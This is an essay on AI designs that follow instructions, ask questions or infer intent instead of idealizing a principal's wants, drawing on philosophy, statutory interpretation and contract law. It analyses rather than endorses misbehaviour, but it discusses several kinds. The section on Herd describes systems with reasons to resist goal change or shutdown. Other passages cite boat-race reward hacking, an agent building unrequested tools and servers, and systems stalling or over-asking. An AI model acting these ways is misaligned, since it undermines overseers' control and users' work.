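# AI designs that follow stated instructions and ask questions instead of idealizing what people want

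## What idealizing a person's wants involves, and three ways of trying to avoid it

The instructions a person gives an AI system are an imperfect guide to what that person wants. People give instructions in a hurry or based on false beliefs, and they leave out cases they never thought of. Some designs therefore have the system act on what the person would want under better conditions, such as having more information or more time to think. Philosophers call this move from actual wants to improved ones idealization. But someone has to decide which conditions count as better, and different decisions can lead the system to do different things for the same person.

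Other designs try to avoid idealizing what people want. Some follow the literal words of the instruction. Some ask the person when the instruction is unclear, and some consider several hypotheses about what the person wants and ask questions to narrow them down. Supporters hope to serve people without a theory of what they would want if they were wiser. Critics suspect that the same decisions still get made in the software's settings, where nobody looks for them. In what follows, the principal is the person who gives the instructions, and the servant is the AI system that carries them out.

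### The settings of an idealization procedure

An idealization procedure is a rule for working out, from a person's actual wants, what they would want if they were better informed, more rational or otherwise improved. Whoever writes the rule must at least decide which information to add, which errors to remove, how long reflection lasts, and how to resolve conflicts among the person's wants.

Adding information is the least controversial part of idealizing a person's wants. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who gives him box A follows his request but doesn't get him the diamond. Removing errors is harder, because the designer must first define what an error is. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to murder a man named Steve and explains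 that Steve hurts other people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never an appropriate reason to kill. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of what Fred wants. Most readers will agree, but this means giving Fred's moral belief priority over his hatred, even though both are his own.

Idealizing a person's wants requires deciding how long the person is imagined to reflect. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week of thought, and a week is long enough for that problem. A decision about how to live has no obvious point at which to stop reflecting. Idealizing also requires a way to handle conflicting preferences. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to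 mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see which one the person picks, or work out which the person would enjoy most. It could also leave the choice alone and only check that the pizza is safe to eat, or predict what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. These are all recognizable ways of helping, but they may lead to different pizzas.

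A more ordinary order shows how the settings work. Suppose the manager of a small office tells her servant to "clear out the old files in the shared folder". The folder is almost full, and she needs room for a large upload this afternoon. The folder holds superseded drafts, a few signed contracts that she has forgotten and that exist nowhere else, and a former colleague's project notes, which nobody has opened for three years.

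One reasonable procedure is to ask what the manager would want if she knew everything about the folder but were otherwise unchanged. Still short of space and time, she would keep the contracts and delete the drafts and the notes. Another reasonable procedure is to suppose that she also had a week to think, free of the deadline, and to let her considered view prevail where it conflicts with her wish for a tidy folder. She would then keep the contracts, delete the drafts, and move the notes to an archive out of respect for the work in them. Whether a servant destroys the notes therefore depends on which procedure it is built on. More facts about the folder cannot settle the choice, since both procedures already include all of them. A designer could defend the first procedure on the grounds that it stays close to the woman who gave the order, or the second on the grounds that this afternoon's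 upload has little to do with what the notes are worth.

### Why the choice of procedure matters

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, the person would favour it after some idealization procedure. He starts his criticism with the fact that a person's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits. An engineer could add knowledge to a simple machine and hold its goal fixed if the goal were written in one place, but with a person the procedure itself has to settle what counts as a value. Carlsmith considers three grounds for choosing a procedure. Full information, which might seem a neutral standard, leaves conflicts between wants unresolved, and the order in which a person learns things may change what they end up valuing. The person's present views about how to reflect may themselves conflict,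 and relying on them means they can't be corrected. Relying on the views the person would hold after idealization is circular, since a process that brainwashed someone could also leave them grateful for it. He allows that many procedures may agree in rejecting some outcomes, just as both of the manager's procedures keep the contracts, but somebody has to choose between procedures where they disagree, as the manager's do over the notes.

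Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what reason there is to idealize. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to trust a person with a good watch, because that person's judgement is more likely to match the actual time, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. A philosopher who holds that value consists in people's attitudes cannot give this reason, because on that view improved attitudes have no independent fact to match. The designer who gives the manager a week to reflect is in a similar position. She can say that the week brings the servant closer to the right treatment of the notes only if something other than the outcome of the week makes a treatment right. The philosopher David Sobel has replied to this challenge, and Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. One defence of idealizing compares value with colour. Even if being red consists in looking red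 to people, what counts is how things look in ordinary light. The comparison suggests that idealizing can be legitimate without an independent fact to track, but it gives the designer less help than she needs, because people broadly agree about good light and have no comparable agreement about how long to think.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and the scale below it

The best-known idealization procedure in writing on AI is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely capable AI should aim at. "Volition" is his word for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and extrapolating it means computing it from a model of the person. The AI would work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together. It would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent"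 refers to. Arbital's later version extrapolates each individual toward more knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control. Arbital also concedes that even "know more" seems value-laden, and advises against using the scheme as a target for a first advanced AI.

Yudkowsky recognized that such a computation could end up far from the person it started with, and he used three rough measures. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The person's actual decision is at distance zero. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, and at a long distance they would not understand the result. In his scheme, as distance grows, an extrapolation keeps much of its weight as a warning but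 quickly loses weight as a positive instruction. When spread and muddle grow too large, a young system stops guessing and calls a programmer. Yudkowsky set a stricter limit for people helping their friends, who should extrapolate no further than the friend would readily accept. That advice is close to minimal extrapolation, which aims to go as little as possible beyond what the principal has said or answered.

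Yudkowsky's Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy divides the range between bare obedience and coherent extrapolated volition into six steps. It appears on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and illustrates the steps with an order to cure a patient's cancer. The table applies them to the manager's folder instead.

| Step | What the servant has to go on | What it does with the manager's order |
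|---|---|---|
| 1. No understanding of intentions | The task alone | Proposes deletions, and she must check every side effect herself |
| 2. Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | General knowledge of what people care about | Proposes a plan that spares the kinds of thing people usually want to keep, such as signed contracts |
| 3. Do What You Know I Understood | A model of what she believes | Reports that the plan would delete contracts she does not expect to lose |
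| 4. Do What I Know I Mean | A predictive model of her behaviour and preferences | Infers that she wants room for the upload, and plans around that |
| 5. Do What I Don't Know I Mean | The same model, extrapolated by a basic step or two | Notices that some further fact might change her mind about the notes |
| 6. Extrapolated volition | The model extrapolated towards the servant's own knowledge and powers of reflection | Does what that improved manager would have told it to do |

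The scale combines two things that a designer can vary separately. Up to the fourth step, the servant learns more and more about the manager as she is. From the fifth step on, it also considers how she would be if she were altered in some respect, which is plainly a form of idealization. (Philosophers dispute whether idealization begins earlier, with working out what a speaker meant.) At the fifth step, LessWrong advises that the servant warn the user and leave the decision with her unless people have strong grounds to trust the model. The page also describes a danger in moving up the scale. A user may be tempted to stop checking a servant that guesses correctly 99% of the time, when the arrangement would be safe only at a far higher success rate.

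### Three strategies and the escape argument

Literal execution means acting on the conventional meaning of the words, without a model of what the speaker wants. Its appeal is clear from an old software feature called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which Warren Teitelman wrote to guess what a user had intended when a command contained an error. According to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, a programmer at the Xerox PARC research centre once typed a command to delete his leftover backup files. There were none, so DWIM treated the command as a request to delete everything and began to do so. He stopped it after it had destroyed about half a dozen files. A literal program would have reported that it found no backups. The entry, which is humorous and anecdotal, adds that Teitelman had built the feature around his own typing mistakes and that it often mishandled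 other people's.

The second strategy is for the servant to follow the instruction where it is clear and ask the principal where it is not, with a question such as "Do you want to keep the contracts?" Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the ability to consult the user before and during a task as an advantage of an AI that carries out limited human orders over one that pursues long-term goals on its own. The entry adds that this requires the servant to recognize when a situation is ambiguous.

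A servant that asks about its uncertainty goes further. It never settles on a single account of what the principal wants, but assigns probabilities to several, treats her words and answers as evidence about which is true, and asks when the answer could change its actions enough to matter. In the manager's case, it might see a 70% chance that she wants the notes gone and a 30% chance that she would want them archived, so it would ask before touching them.

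Those who hope that these strategies avoid idealization altogether can put their case as an argument with two premises, which may be called the escape argument:

1. A servant needs an idealization procedure only where it acts on something other than what the principal has said or answered.
2. A servant that executes literally, asks, or queries its uncertainty never acts on anything other than what the principal has said or answered.
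3. Therefore such a servant needs no idealization procedure.

Published claims for these designs tend to be more modest. For example, *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* defends its central goal of doing what the user means and checking because this avoids having to specify human values precisely and stably. A design could avoid specifying values and still idealize the user's wants in small ways.

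The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The argument depends most on the second, which holds only for a servant that waits for real answers. In a discussion attached to the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a servant that consults a human with small probability and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the human would have said. He argues that constant consultation would soon become impractical, and doubts that any servant could carry out instructions well without being able to make such predictions. Yudkowsky replies that a cautious servant that keeps its side effects small and reports the large ones for checking may be much easier to build than one that predicts human judgement in general. The escape argument does not cover the predicting servant, whoever is right about the engineering, because that servant acts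 on answers nobody gave.

### A test for hidden idealization choices

Checking the second premise calls for a way to recognize idealization in a design that has no component by that name. A hidden idealization choice is a design setting that meets three conditions:

1. Changing the setting changes what the servant does on the same words, answers and facts.
2. The principal has not fixed the setting.
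3. A designer can defend the setting only by appeal to what the principal would want under other conditions.

The first condition excludes settings that have no effect, such as the order in which the servant lists the folder before it acts. The second excludes anything the manager has decided herself, such as the meaning of "old" if she has told the servant that it means more than two years old.

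Without the third condition the test would be far too broad, because every servant that understands language relies on conventions its principal never laid down. In an office, "files" means documents on a disk and not steel tools, and "clear out" means to remove things, not to list them. These conventions meet the first two conditions, since the principal didn't lay them down and a servant with different ones would behave differently on the same order. They fail the third because a designer can defend them by pointing to how English speakers use the words, and a lexicographer could check that claim without asking what anyone would want after reflection.

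A rule that the servant spares any old file with only one copy is different, because no convention of English ties the word "old" to the number of copies. If the designer's only defence is that the manager would object to the loss if she knew of it, the rule is a hidden idealization choice, even if it is sensible. If the firm has a written policy against deleting sole copies, the designer can cite that instead, and the rule is no longer a hidden idealization choice. Following conventions of English doesn't require idealization, because the manager already wants the servant to understand her when she gives the order. A critic might object that the servant follows them because she would want to be understood, but nobody has to imagine her better informed or more patient to conclude that she wants this.

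## Keeping to the literal words, and what the words leave open

Literal execution seems to leave a designer the least room of the three strategies to add her own views about what people ought to want. A literal servant knows English and can tell which folder "the shared folder" refers to, but it doesn't consider why the manager gave the order.

### The case for literal execution

A literal servant is predictable because it does the same thing whenever it is given the same words and the same folder. The manager can therefore learn what "clear out" does, much as computer users learn what a delete command does. A servant that guesses at her purposes may carry out the same order differently after learning something new about her.

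Other people can also check a literal servant's work. An auditor with the order, a dictionary and a log of deleted files can tell whether the servant obeyed without knowing what the manager had in mind. If the servant acts on inferred wishes, the auditor has to check the inference as well. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, which presents Yudkowsky's six-step scale, lists further risks of moving up from the bottom step. A system that bases its plans on a model of the user's wishes has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to break. An accurate psychological model of people could also make it easier for a system to deceive its programmers if something else had already gone wrong. Arbital also describes a "behaviorist genie", which may know a great deal about the material world but models human minds only in very limited ways or not at all.

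The last advantage of a literal servant is that the manager keeps her authority. Her instructions determine what happens, and if she dislikes the result, she knows what to change. A servant that sets aside her instructions to follow her deeper wishes may be right about those wishes, but she can no longer decide a matter just by saying so.

### Background assumptions

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) retells a short dialogue that Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores made up for their 1987 book on AI. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other says yes. The first can't see any and asks where it is. The other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The "yes" was literally true, but most people would say it didn't answer what the first person meant to ask.

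The philosopher John Searle (1978) used cases like this in *Literal meaning* to challenge the view that a sentence has a literal meaning independently of any context. He argued that a sentence has a literal meaning only relative to a set of background assumptions. Without them, it doesn't determine what would make it true or, if it is an order, what would count as obeying it.

Searle's later examples show this with orders. A customer asks for a steak with fried potatoes. He doesn't add that the waiter should bring it to the table and not to his house, or that the steak should not be encased in concrete, yet a waiter who got either of these wrong would not have carried out the order. Someone told to cut the grass has not obeyed if he stabs it with a knife, and neither has someone told to cut a cake who runs over it with a lawnmower. Searle denies that "cut" is ambiguous or that either speaker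 is using it loosely. The difference comes from what everyone takes for granted about grass and cakes.

*The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) concludes from these cases that every utterance depends on an indefinite number of background assumptions, and that changing one of them can change what counts as obeying. If shops sold grass in strips to customers who wanted a lawn in a hurry, a knife might be the right tool for cutting grass. A speaker can't solve the problem by writing the assumptions into the order, because understanding each new clause requires further assumptions. For example, a manager who adds "but keep anything important" depends on the servant's understanding of "important".

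Most contemporary theorists disagree, as Recanati acknowledges. They hold that the meaning of a sentence does fix its truth conditions, once one knows who is speaking and when. Searle himself had earlier defended the principle that whatever can be meant can be said. He later maintained that his new argument was compatible with the principle, although Recanati thinks the two conflict on the natural reading. The linguist Jerrold Katz held a similar principle and explained that people still leave so much unsaid because relying on context lets them speak far more concisely. If Katz is right, a manager with unlimited patience could write an order that left nothing to the background. But a servant that receives only her short order must get the rest of what she meant from somewhere else, whichever side is right about where literal meaning ends.

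The manager's order to "clear out the old files in the shared folder" shows how much can depend on what the words leave open. "Old" has two dictionary senses that could apply here: the file has existed for a long time, or something newer has replaced it. Suppose the contracts are five years old and still in force. If "old" refers to age, it covers the contracts and the project notes but not a draft that someone replaced last week. If it means "replaced", it covers the draft and leaves out the contracts, while the notes are a doubtful case because nothing replaced them. The choice of sense therefore decides whether the firm loses its contracts. A designer who picks age must then decide whether to count from the day someone created the file, last changed it or last opened it, and where to put the cutoff.

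"Clear out" also leaves open what to do with the files once they are out of the folder. People clear out an attic by throwing things away or by taking boxes to a storage unit. If the archive shares the folder's storage allowance, moving the files there would leave no room for the afternoon's upload. A literal servant has no reason to consider this, since the manager didn't mention an upload in the order.

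### Wishes and vetoes

The best-known warning about granting wishes literally is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). It imagines someone in a wheelchair whose aged mother is trapped in a burning building. This person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user picks out the mother with a photograph and a scanner, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

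Forbidding explosions doesn't help, because the mother might then fall from a second-floor window and break her neck. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, and its makers have set the device to avoid almost any future in which the user presses it. But the device can do this by stopping the user from pressing the button, without preventing what he would regret. As he reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills him.

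Each patch rules out one path to a bad result, and the user can't think of all the paths in advance. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He adds that a genie that shared all the user's standards would be safe, but it wouldn't need a wish.

This conclusion is too strong if it is applied to following instructions literally, because the pump only increases a distance and uses no language. If Searle is right, the conventional meaning of "Get my mother out of that building!" already includes much of the ordinary human concern that the pump's settings lack, so a person who shouts it and receives a corpse can fairly say that nobody carried out the order. The disaster also depends on how strongly the pump favours the mother's being outside. Firefighters rescue people from burning buildings more often than explosions throw them clear, so a pump that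 favoured this outcome only mildly would be more likely to produce a rescue.

In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky adds that the story is about how much information it takes to say what an AI should aim at, not about what an AI could understand. His point stands even if a very capable system already has that information and can predict human values well. A literal servant could know that the manager would be horrified to lose the contracts and still delete them, because its design gives that knowledge no role in carrying out the order.

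An AI that follows only the literal words leaves the user to supply the judgement. At the bottom step of the Do-What-I-Mean scale, a user who asks for a cancer cure may have to veto plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient. An AI with a general idea of human health needs fewer rounds of questions, because it will propose sealing the blood vessels it cuts without being told. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* treats checking as part of the problem, so the AI must find an acceptable plan and the user must be able to confirm that it is acceptable.

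To use a veto, the manager would have to read a list of proposed deletions and notice the contracts, which she has forgotten about. If the folder holds thousands of files, checking the list would be much of the job she was trying to hand over. A veto leaves the decision to her, as supporters of literal execution want, but it protects her only to the extent that she reads the list carefully.

### How textualist judges read statutes

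Courts have long carried out instructions from people they can't consult. A legislature passes a statute, its members leave office, and judges apply the words to cases that nobody foresaw. Even the phrase "what the statute means" is ambiguous. The legal scholar Richard Fallon finds that lawyers use "meaning" in a surprising number of senses, including the literal, the contextual, the intended and the reasonable.

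Textualists are judges and scholars who believe that the text is the law. According to an account from the Federalist Society, an American organization of conservative and libertarian lawyers, a textualist asks how "a reasonable, well-informed person" would best understand the text in its historical and linguistic context. Textualists disregard what the legislators privately wished and what a better law would have said. Purposivists, their main rivals, think the law is what the legislators intended.

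Textualists generally reject bare literalism. Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained why in *Biden v. Nebraska*, the 2023 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a student loan forgiveness programme. Her opinion describes a parent who leaves her young children with a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett grants that the trip may fit the instruction literally, but doubts that it fits any reasonable understanding of it. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, presents the underlying idea as a claim about how people talk, which is that they don't empower an agent to do something with high stakes unless they say so clearly.

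Assuming an idealized reader does not require idealizing what the author wanted. The reasonable reader looks idealized because few actual readers are so well informed. Knowing more about grammar, history and the subject of a statute helps this reader understand the words without imagining a wiser legislature. The author's wants are idealized only if the reader's reasonableness includes a view about what a sensible author would have wanted to authorize.

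Critics suspect that it does. *Text and “Context”*, another post on Notice & Comment, argues that Barrett's own examples undermine her distinction between reading words in context and adding a substantive judgement to them. Other critics dispute her account of how ordinary people read. *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, examines the claim that they read such grants of power narrowly when the stakes are high. Squitieri's *Placing Legal Context in Context* reports that some scholars cite empirical research suggesting that ordinary readers do not take the stakes into account in the way Barrett's argument requires.

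Squitieri replies that "ordinary meaning" is a legal concept, so the critics are looking in the wrong place. Neibart (2026), in *Lawyer's Meaning is Lawful Meaning*, goes further and recommends abandoning ordinary meaning. He argues that textualism's reasonable reader has always resembled a trained lawyer, and that the right conventions for reading statutes are the accepted customs of the legal profession.

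This is a good reply to the charge of idealization. Customs are facts about what a group does, and an outsider can study them without asking what anyone would want after reflection. The drawback is that many of the people who must live under a statute have never learned lawyers' customs. A servant that read the manager's order by software engineers' conventions would have the same fault. It wouldn't idealize her wants, but it would follow rules she doesn't know.

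The reply also works only when the conventions give an answer. In *Learning Resources*, a Supreme Court case about presidential tariffs, the justices split six to three and wrote seven opinions. According to a commentary that Practice Source reposted, every justice wrote or joined an opinion that appealed to common sense, and many of these appeals expressed controversial intuitions about how government should work. Justice Neil Gorsuch, himself a textualist, criticized Barrett's use of the idea. When trained readers who share the same conventions disagree about what is sensible, knowing those conventions can't decide the case.

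Courts face the issue most openly when a clear text leads to an absurd result. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), prosecutors charged a sheriff with knowingly obstructing the mail because he had arrested a mail carrier on a murder charge. The statute's words seemed to cover the arrest, but the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant them to. *The Absurdity Doctrine* (Manning, 2003) explains the reasoning behind such rulings. Legislators have limited foresight and time, so general language sometimes has results they didn't expect. If a result conflicts with widely shared values, judges assume that Congress would not have intended it "had it considered the question explicitly".

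Manning rejects this reasoning on textualist grounds. Legislation comes out of bargaining, and a statute's exact wording may have been essential to getting it passed, for reasons nobody can now recover. A judge who repairs the text may therefore undo a compromise to serve an intention Congress never had. Manning also argues that letting courts refuse absurd results under their own power to declare the law conflicts with the constitutional structure. But Huang, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, notes the scholar Tara Grove's observation that a "flexible" strand of textualism is compatible with the exception.

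Manning's point about bargaining applies less to the manager's order, because she didn't have to negotiate its wording with anyone. The point would apply to an office policy that several departments had drafted together. If a servant "repaired" an odd exception in such a policy, it might remove the clause that had persuaded the legal department to agree.

### Default rules for gaps

Many instructions don't address the point that needs deciding, and they often don't say what means to use. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable, an AI system, to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. According to Schneier and Raghavan, while he was away it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tools, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local web server to take measurements. It found the bug. Willison had neither requested nor forbidden any of these steps. Schneier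 and Raghavan distinguish an agent that misreads the goal, such as one that buys a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup, from an agent that gets the goal right but does damage in pursuing it, such as one that books a flight by hacking the airline. They would judge both by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.

Contract lawyers have studied such gaps in detail. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the economists' ideal of a complete contingent contract, which specifies what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and courts can't verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Even a contract that looks complete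 can have gaps. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the same problem in reward functions, which tell a learning system how good each action is. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every pair of input and output, and there are far too many possible outputs to cover. When a human contract leaves something out, culture and law supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell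 and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could also use culture and law to fill such gaps.

Courts can discover some implied terms but have to choose others. If pea traders customarily excuse delivery after a hurricane, a court can learn this by asking them. Without a custom, the court needs a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise. The usual choice is a majoritarian default, the term most parties would have wanted. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes choose a penalty default, a term that at least one side dislikes, to give the parties a reason to state what they want. When a contract for goods in the United States doesn't state a price, courts fill in a reasonable one. When it doesn't state a quantity, they generally refuse to enforce it, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. Buyers and sellers therefore write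 the quantity down, since a contract for zero is no use to them.

A designer could follow either model. Under a majoritarian default, the designer would find out what most office managers want done with a departed colleague's notes and have the servant do that. Under a penalty default, the servant might refuse to delete anything until the manager gives a cutoff date. The refusal would prompt the manager to be specific, if she knows about the rule and has time to respond before the upload.

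A penalty for silence is useful only if it falls on whoever has the missing information. The pea buyer knows how many peas she needs, but the manager has forgotten that the contracts are in the folder, so penalizing her silence can't make her mention them. The servant can see that no other copies exist, so the burden should fall on the servant. An order to delete shouldn't cover the only copy of a document unless the servant has first told the manager about it.

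### Doing nothing as a default

The rule "when in doubt, do nothing" may seem to avoid the problem, because a servant that follows it adds nothing of its own to the order and leaves the principal to fill the gap. In most offices it would be sensible for the contracts, because the manager can still delete them tomorrow but can't recover them once they're deleted.

In other cases the harm comes from waiting. Suppose a capable servant stands outside Yudkowsky's burning building and is ordered to get the mother out. The only way in is through a neighbour's wall, and the order doesn't say whether the servant may break it. If the servant waits for an answer, the mother dies. The manager could suffer a smaller harm of the same kind. If her upload is a bid due this afternoon and the servant leaves the folder untouched because it is unsure about the notes, she loses the bid. Schneier and Raghavan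 warn test designers that an AI system could earn a perfect score for avoiding unwanted actions by stalling, refusing or "drowning the user in clarifying questions".

It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the office software will tonight delete every file that nobody has opened for three years, and the servant can suspend the deletion. If doing nothing means not intervening, the notes will be gone by morning, but if it means leaving the folder as it is, the servant has to suspend the deletion. The manager's words and the facts about the folder are the same in both cases, so the designer must decide which reading to build in.

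In a discussion with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky defends a cautious servant that would act but keep its side effects small. He warns that a naive version could end up rearranging the whole universe to minimize "impact". Christiano sees little hope for any version that doesn't predict what the user would describe as a harm.

The folder example suggests that both are partly right. A designer can measure impact without a theory of what the manager wants, for example by counting the bytes the servant deletes. But by that measure, deleting a gigabyte of duplicate photographs is a far larger change than deleting a one-page contract. To get the comparison right, the designer has to weight files by how much their loss matters to someone. The obvious person is the manager, who has forgotten that the contract exists.

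### Which settings are hidden idealization choices

Searle's argument is a problem for the second premise of the escape argument, that a literal servant acts only on what the principal has said or answered. If Searle is right, every servant relies on unstated assumptions. But many of these assumptions are conventions, which the test doesn't count as idealization, so the test's result for each setting depends on how the designer can defend it.

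| Setting | Defence that doesn't appeal to improved wants | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| "Files" means documents, and a steak goes on the table | What English speakers mean and take for granted | Convention |
| Age cutoff for "old" | A firm's policy or the custom of the office | Convention where one exists |
| Majoritarian default | A custom that the principal already relies on | Hidden idealization choice without such a custom |
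| Penalty default | It gives a principal who knows the rule a reason to speak | Not an idealization |
| Exception for absurd results | The servant or its maker may refuse certain results outright | Hidden idealization choice if the defence is what the principal would have intended |
| Doing nothing when in doubt | Silence gives the servant no authority to act | Not an idealization, but not neutral |
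| Impact weighted by what the principal would mind losing | None | Hidden idealization choice |

The majoritarian default comes close to idealizing. A designer who knows what most managers choose still needs a reason to apply that choice to this manager. The natural reason is that this manager would probably choose the same if she thought about the question. That imagines her as different in only one respect, which is about as small as an idealization can be, but it meets the third condition of the test.

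A designer can also avoid idealization by having her servant refuse absurd results outright. Such a servant won't help to imprison a sheriff for arresting a murder suspect, whatever the principal would think on reflection, so the designer needs no theory of what the principal wants. But this takes some authority away from the principal, and the principal's authority was one of the main attractions of literal execution.

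Doing nothing can also be reasonably defended on grounds of authority, but the principal then bears the losses from delay. Designers who find this unacceptable in a fire will add an exception for emergencies. Doctors rely on a similar exception when they treat an unconscious patient, and they commonly justify it by what the patient would agree to if awake. A designer who borrows that justification has made a hidden choice to idealize what the principal wants, though it is hard to object to that choice for the burning building.

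Whether to delete or archive the notes depends on how much space there is. If there is plenty, archiving leaves the final decision with the manager, and the designer can defend it on that ground alone. If the archive would use up the space she needs for the upload, she loses the notes if they are deleted and the upload if they are archived. Neither option then leaves the whole decision to her. A rule that ranks the two losses by which one she would regret more if she knew about both is idealizing what she wants without saying so.

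Choosing between the two senses of "old" is harder to classify. A study of how office workers use the phrase "old files" might show that one sense is more common, and a designer could build in that sense as a convention. But the manager had a nearly full folder in front of her when she used the phrase, and she may have meant the less common sense. To get this right, a servant has to consider what she meant.

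## Whether working out what a speaker meant is already idealizing

A servant can work out what its manager meant, rather than execute her words literally, without imagining an improved version of her. People do this all the time. A host who hears "Can you reach the salt?" passes the salt without asking what the guest would want on reflection. Some writers on AI hope to build systems that rely on this skill. Others argue that a system good enough at it would have to work out what people would want if they were wiser.

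### Do what I mean and check

In his 2024 essay *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd, who writes about aligning advanced AI, proposed a design he calls "do what I mean and check". The AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, rather than what they want, and its designers make following instructions in the sense people meant them its central goal. It checks with its principal before doing anything consequential. Herd doesn't even want it to aim at being helpful, since it would then have to decide for itself what counts as help.

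Herd's model for such an AI is a good employee. The first time they are asked to prepare some reports, this employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. When told to increase sales of one product, they avoid a strategy that would take those sales from another of the company's products, because the boss might not want that. When told to create a European division, they consult the boss before making commitments, even when they are sure a plan would work, because each plan opens some opportunities and closes others. Even if they are quite certain that the boss deep down wants a vacation, they don't arrange a month's cover without asking.

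The vacation case separates this design most clearly from extrapolated volition. The employee knows what the boss wants, but the boss hasn't asked for it, so the employee leaves the calendar alone. The sales case is less clear. If the boss was thinking only of the first product, it seems doubtful that sparing the second product was part of what the boss meant. The employee seems to rely instead on what bosses generally want. Herd could answer that the employee only holds back from a doubtful plan, and that the boss can still order it.

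Herd's fuller definition of the goal also goes beyond what the speaker meant. He says the servant should do what its principal has told it to do, will tell it to do, and "would tell it to do right now". The last phrase refers to an instruction nobody has given. Herd's servant therefore fits the escape argument only if it checks before acting on a guess about such an instruction. A designer must also decide which steps are consequential enough to check.

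In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd concedes that the approach is harder than he first thought, but still considers it probably easier than giving an AI human values. One problem is that a system trained to put its latest instruction first, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goal, because it would then fail to fetch the coffee. Herd considers giving the next instruction priority over the current one, but the system would then have a reason to resist being shut down, since it couldn't follow the next instruction.

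His best repair is a ranked list of standing orders. The system's first priority is to shut down when told to, its second is to stay open to new instructions, and its third is to pursue the latest one. He admits that this feels like a "clumsy hack". He also suggests that the system might shut down if it estimates that the chance its principal would want it to is above a certain threshold. The system would then be guessing again about what the principal would want, and somebody would have to set the threshold.

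The other problems Herd lists are less about interpretation. He has no good solution for impostors or for groups whose members give conflicting orders, and he worries about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a system into obeying unauthorized users. Obedient systems would also carry out foolish or malicious orders, which becomes more dangerous as more people control such systems. Finally, developers train systems both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A system that remembers its own reasoning about these conflicting aims might change how it interprets them, in ways that are hard to predict.

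### The argument that following intent becomes extrapolated volition

In October 2025, Joe Rogero published *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, which argues against the idea that an AI could follow its developers' intent without sharing their deeper values. The essay is part of a sequence called *Against Muddling Through*, which criticizes plans that rely on AIs to do most alignment work. Such plans need AIs that are reliable enough to help before anyone has worked out how to give them the right values. Rogero doubts that such AIs can exist, because neither people nor institutions have a single coherent intent to follow. He presents the essay as an account of his confusion and invites correction.

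His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so an AI must either resolve the ambiguity by its own judgement or ask.
2. When it uses its own judgement, it must resolve the ambiguity in a way its developers would endorse.
3. When it asks, the answer contains new ambiguities, so the AI must eventually judge for itself when to stop asking and act.
4. Instructions conflict, and the AI must anticipate how its developers would make the trade-off, or recognize that the case is unusual and ask.
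5. The AI must follow the spirit of a request over its letter, and must refuse a request whose consequences would be horrible by the developers' own values, even if it understands the request perfectly.
6. An AI that does all this in general is in effect carrying out its developers' extrapolated volition, and an AI that doesn't will at some point depart from what they want.

Rogero concludes that following intent either turns into extrapolated volition or breaks down. He expects the breakdown to come by the time an AI can do alignment research better than the best humans.

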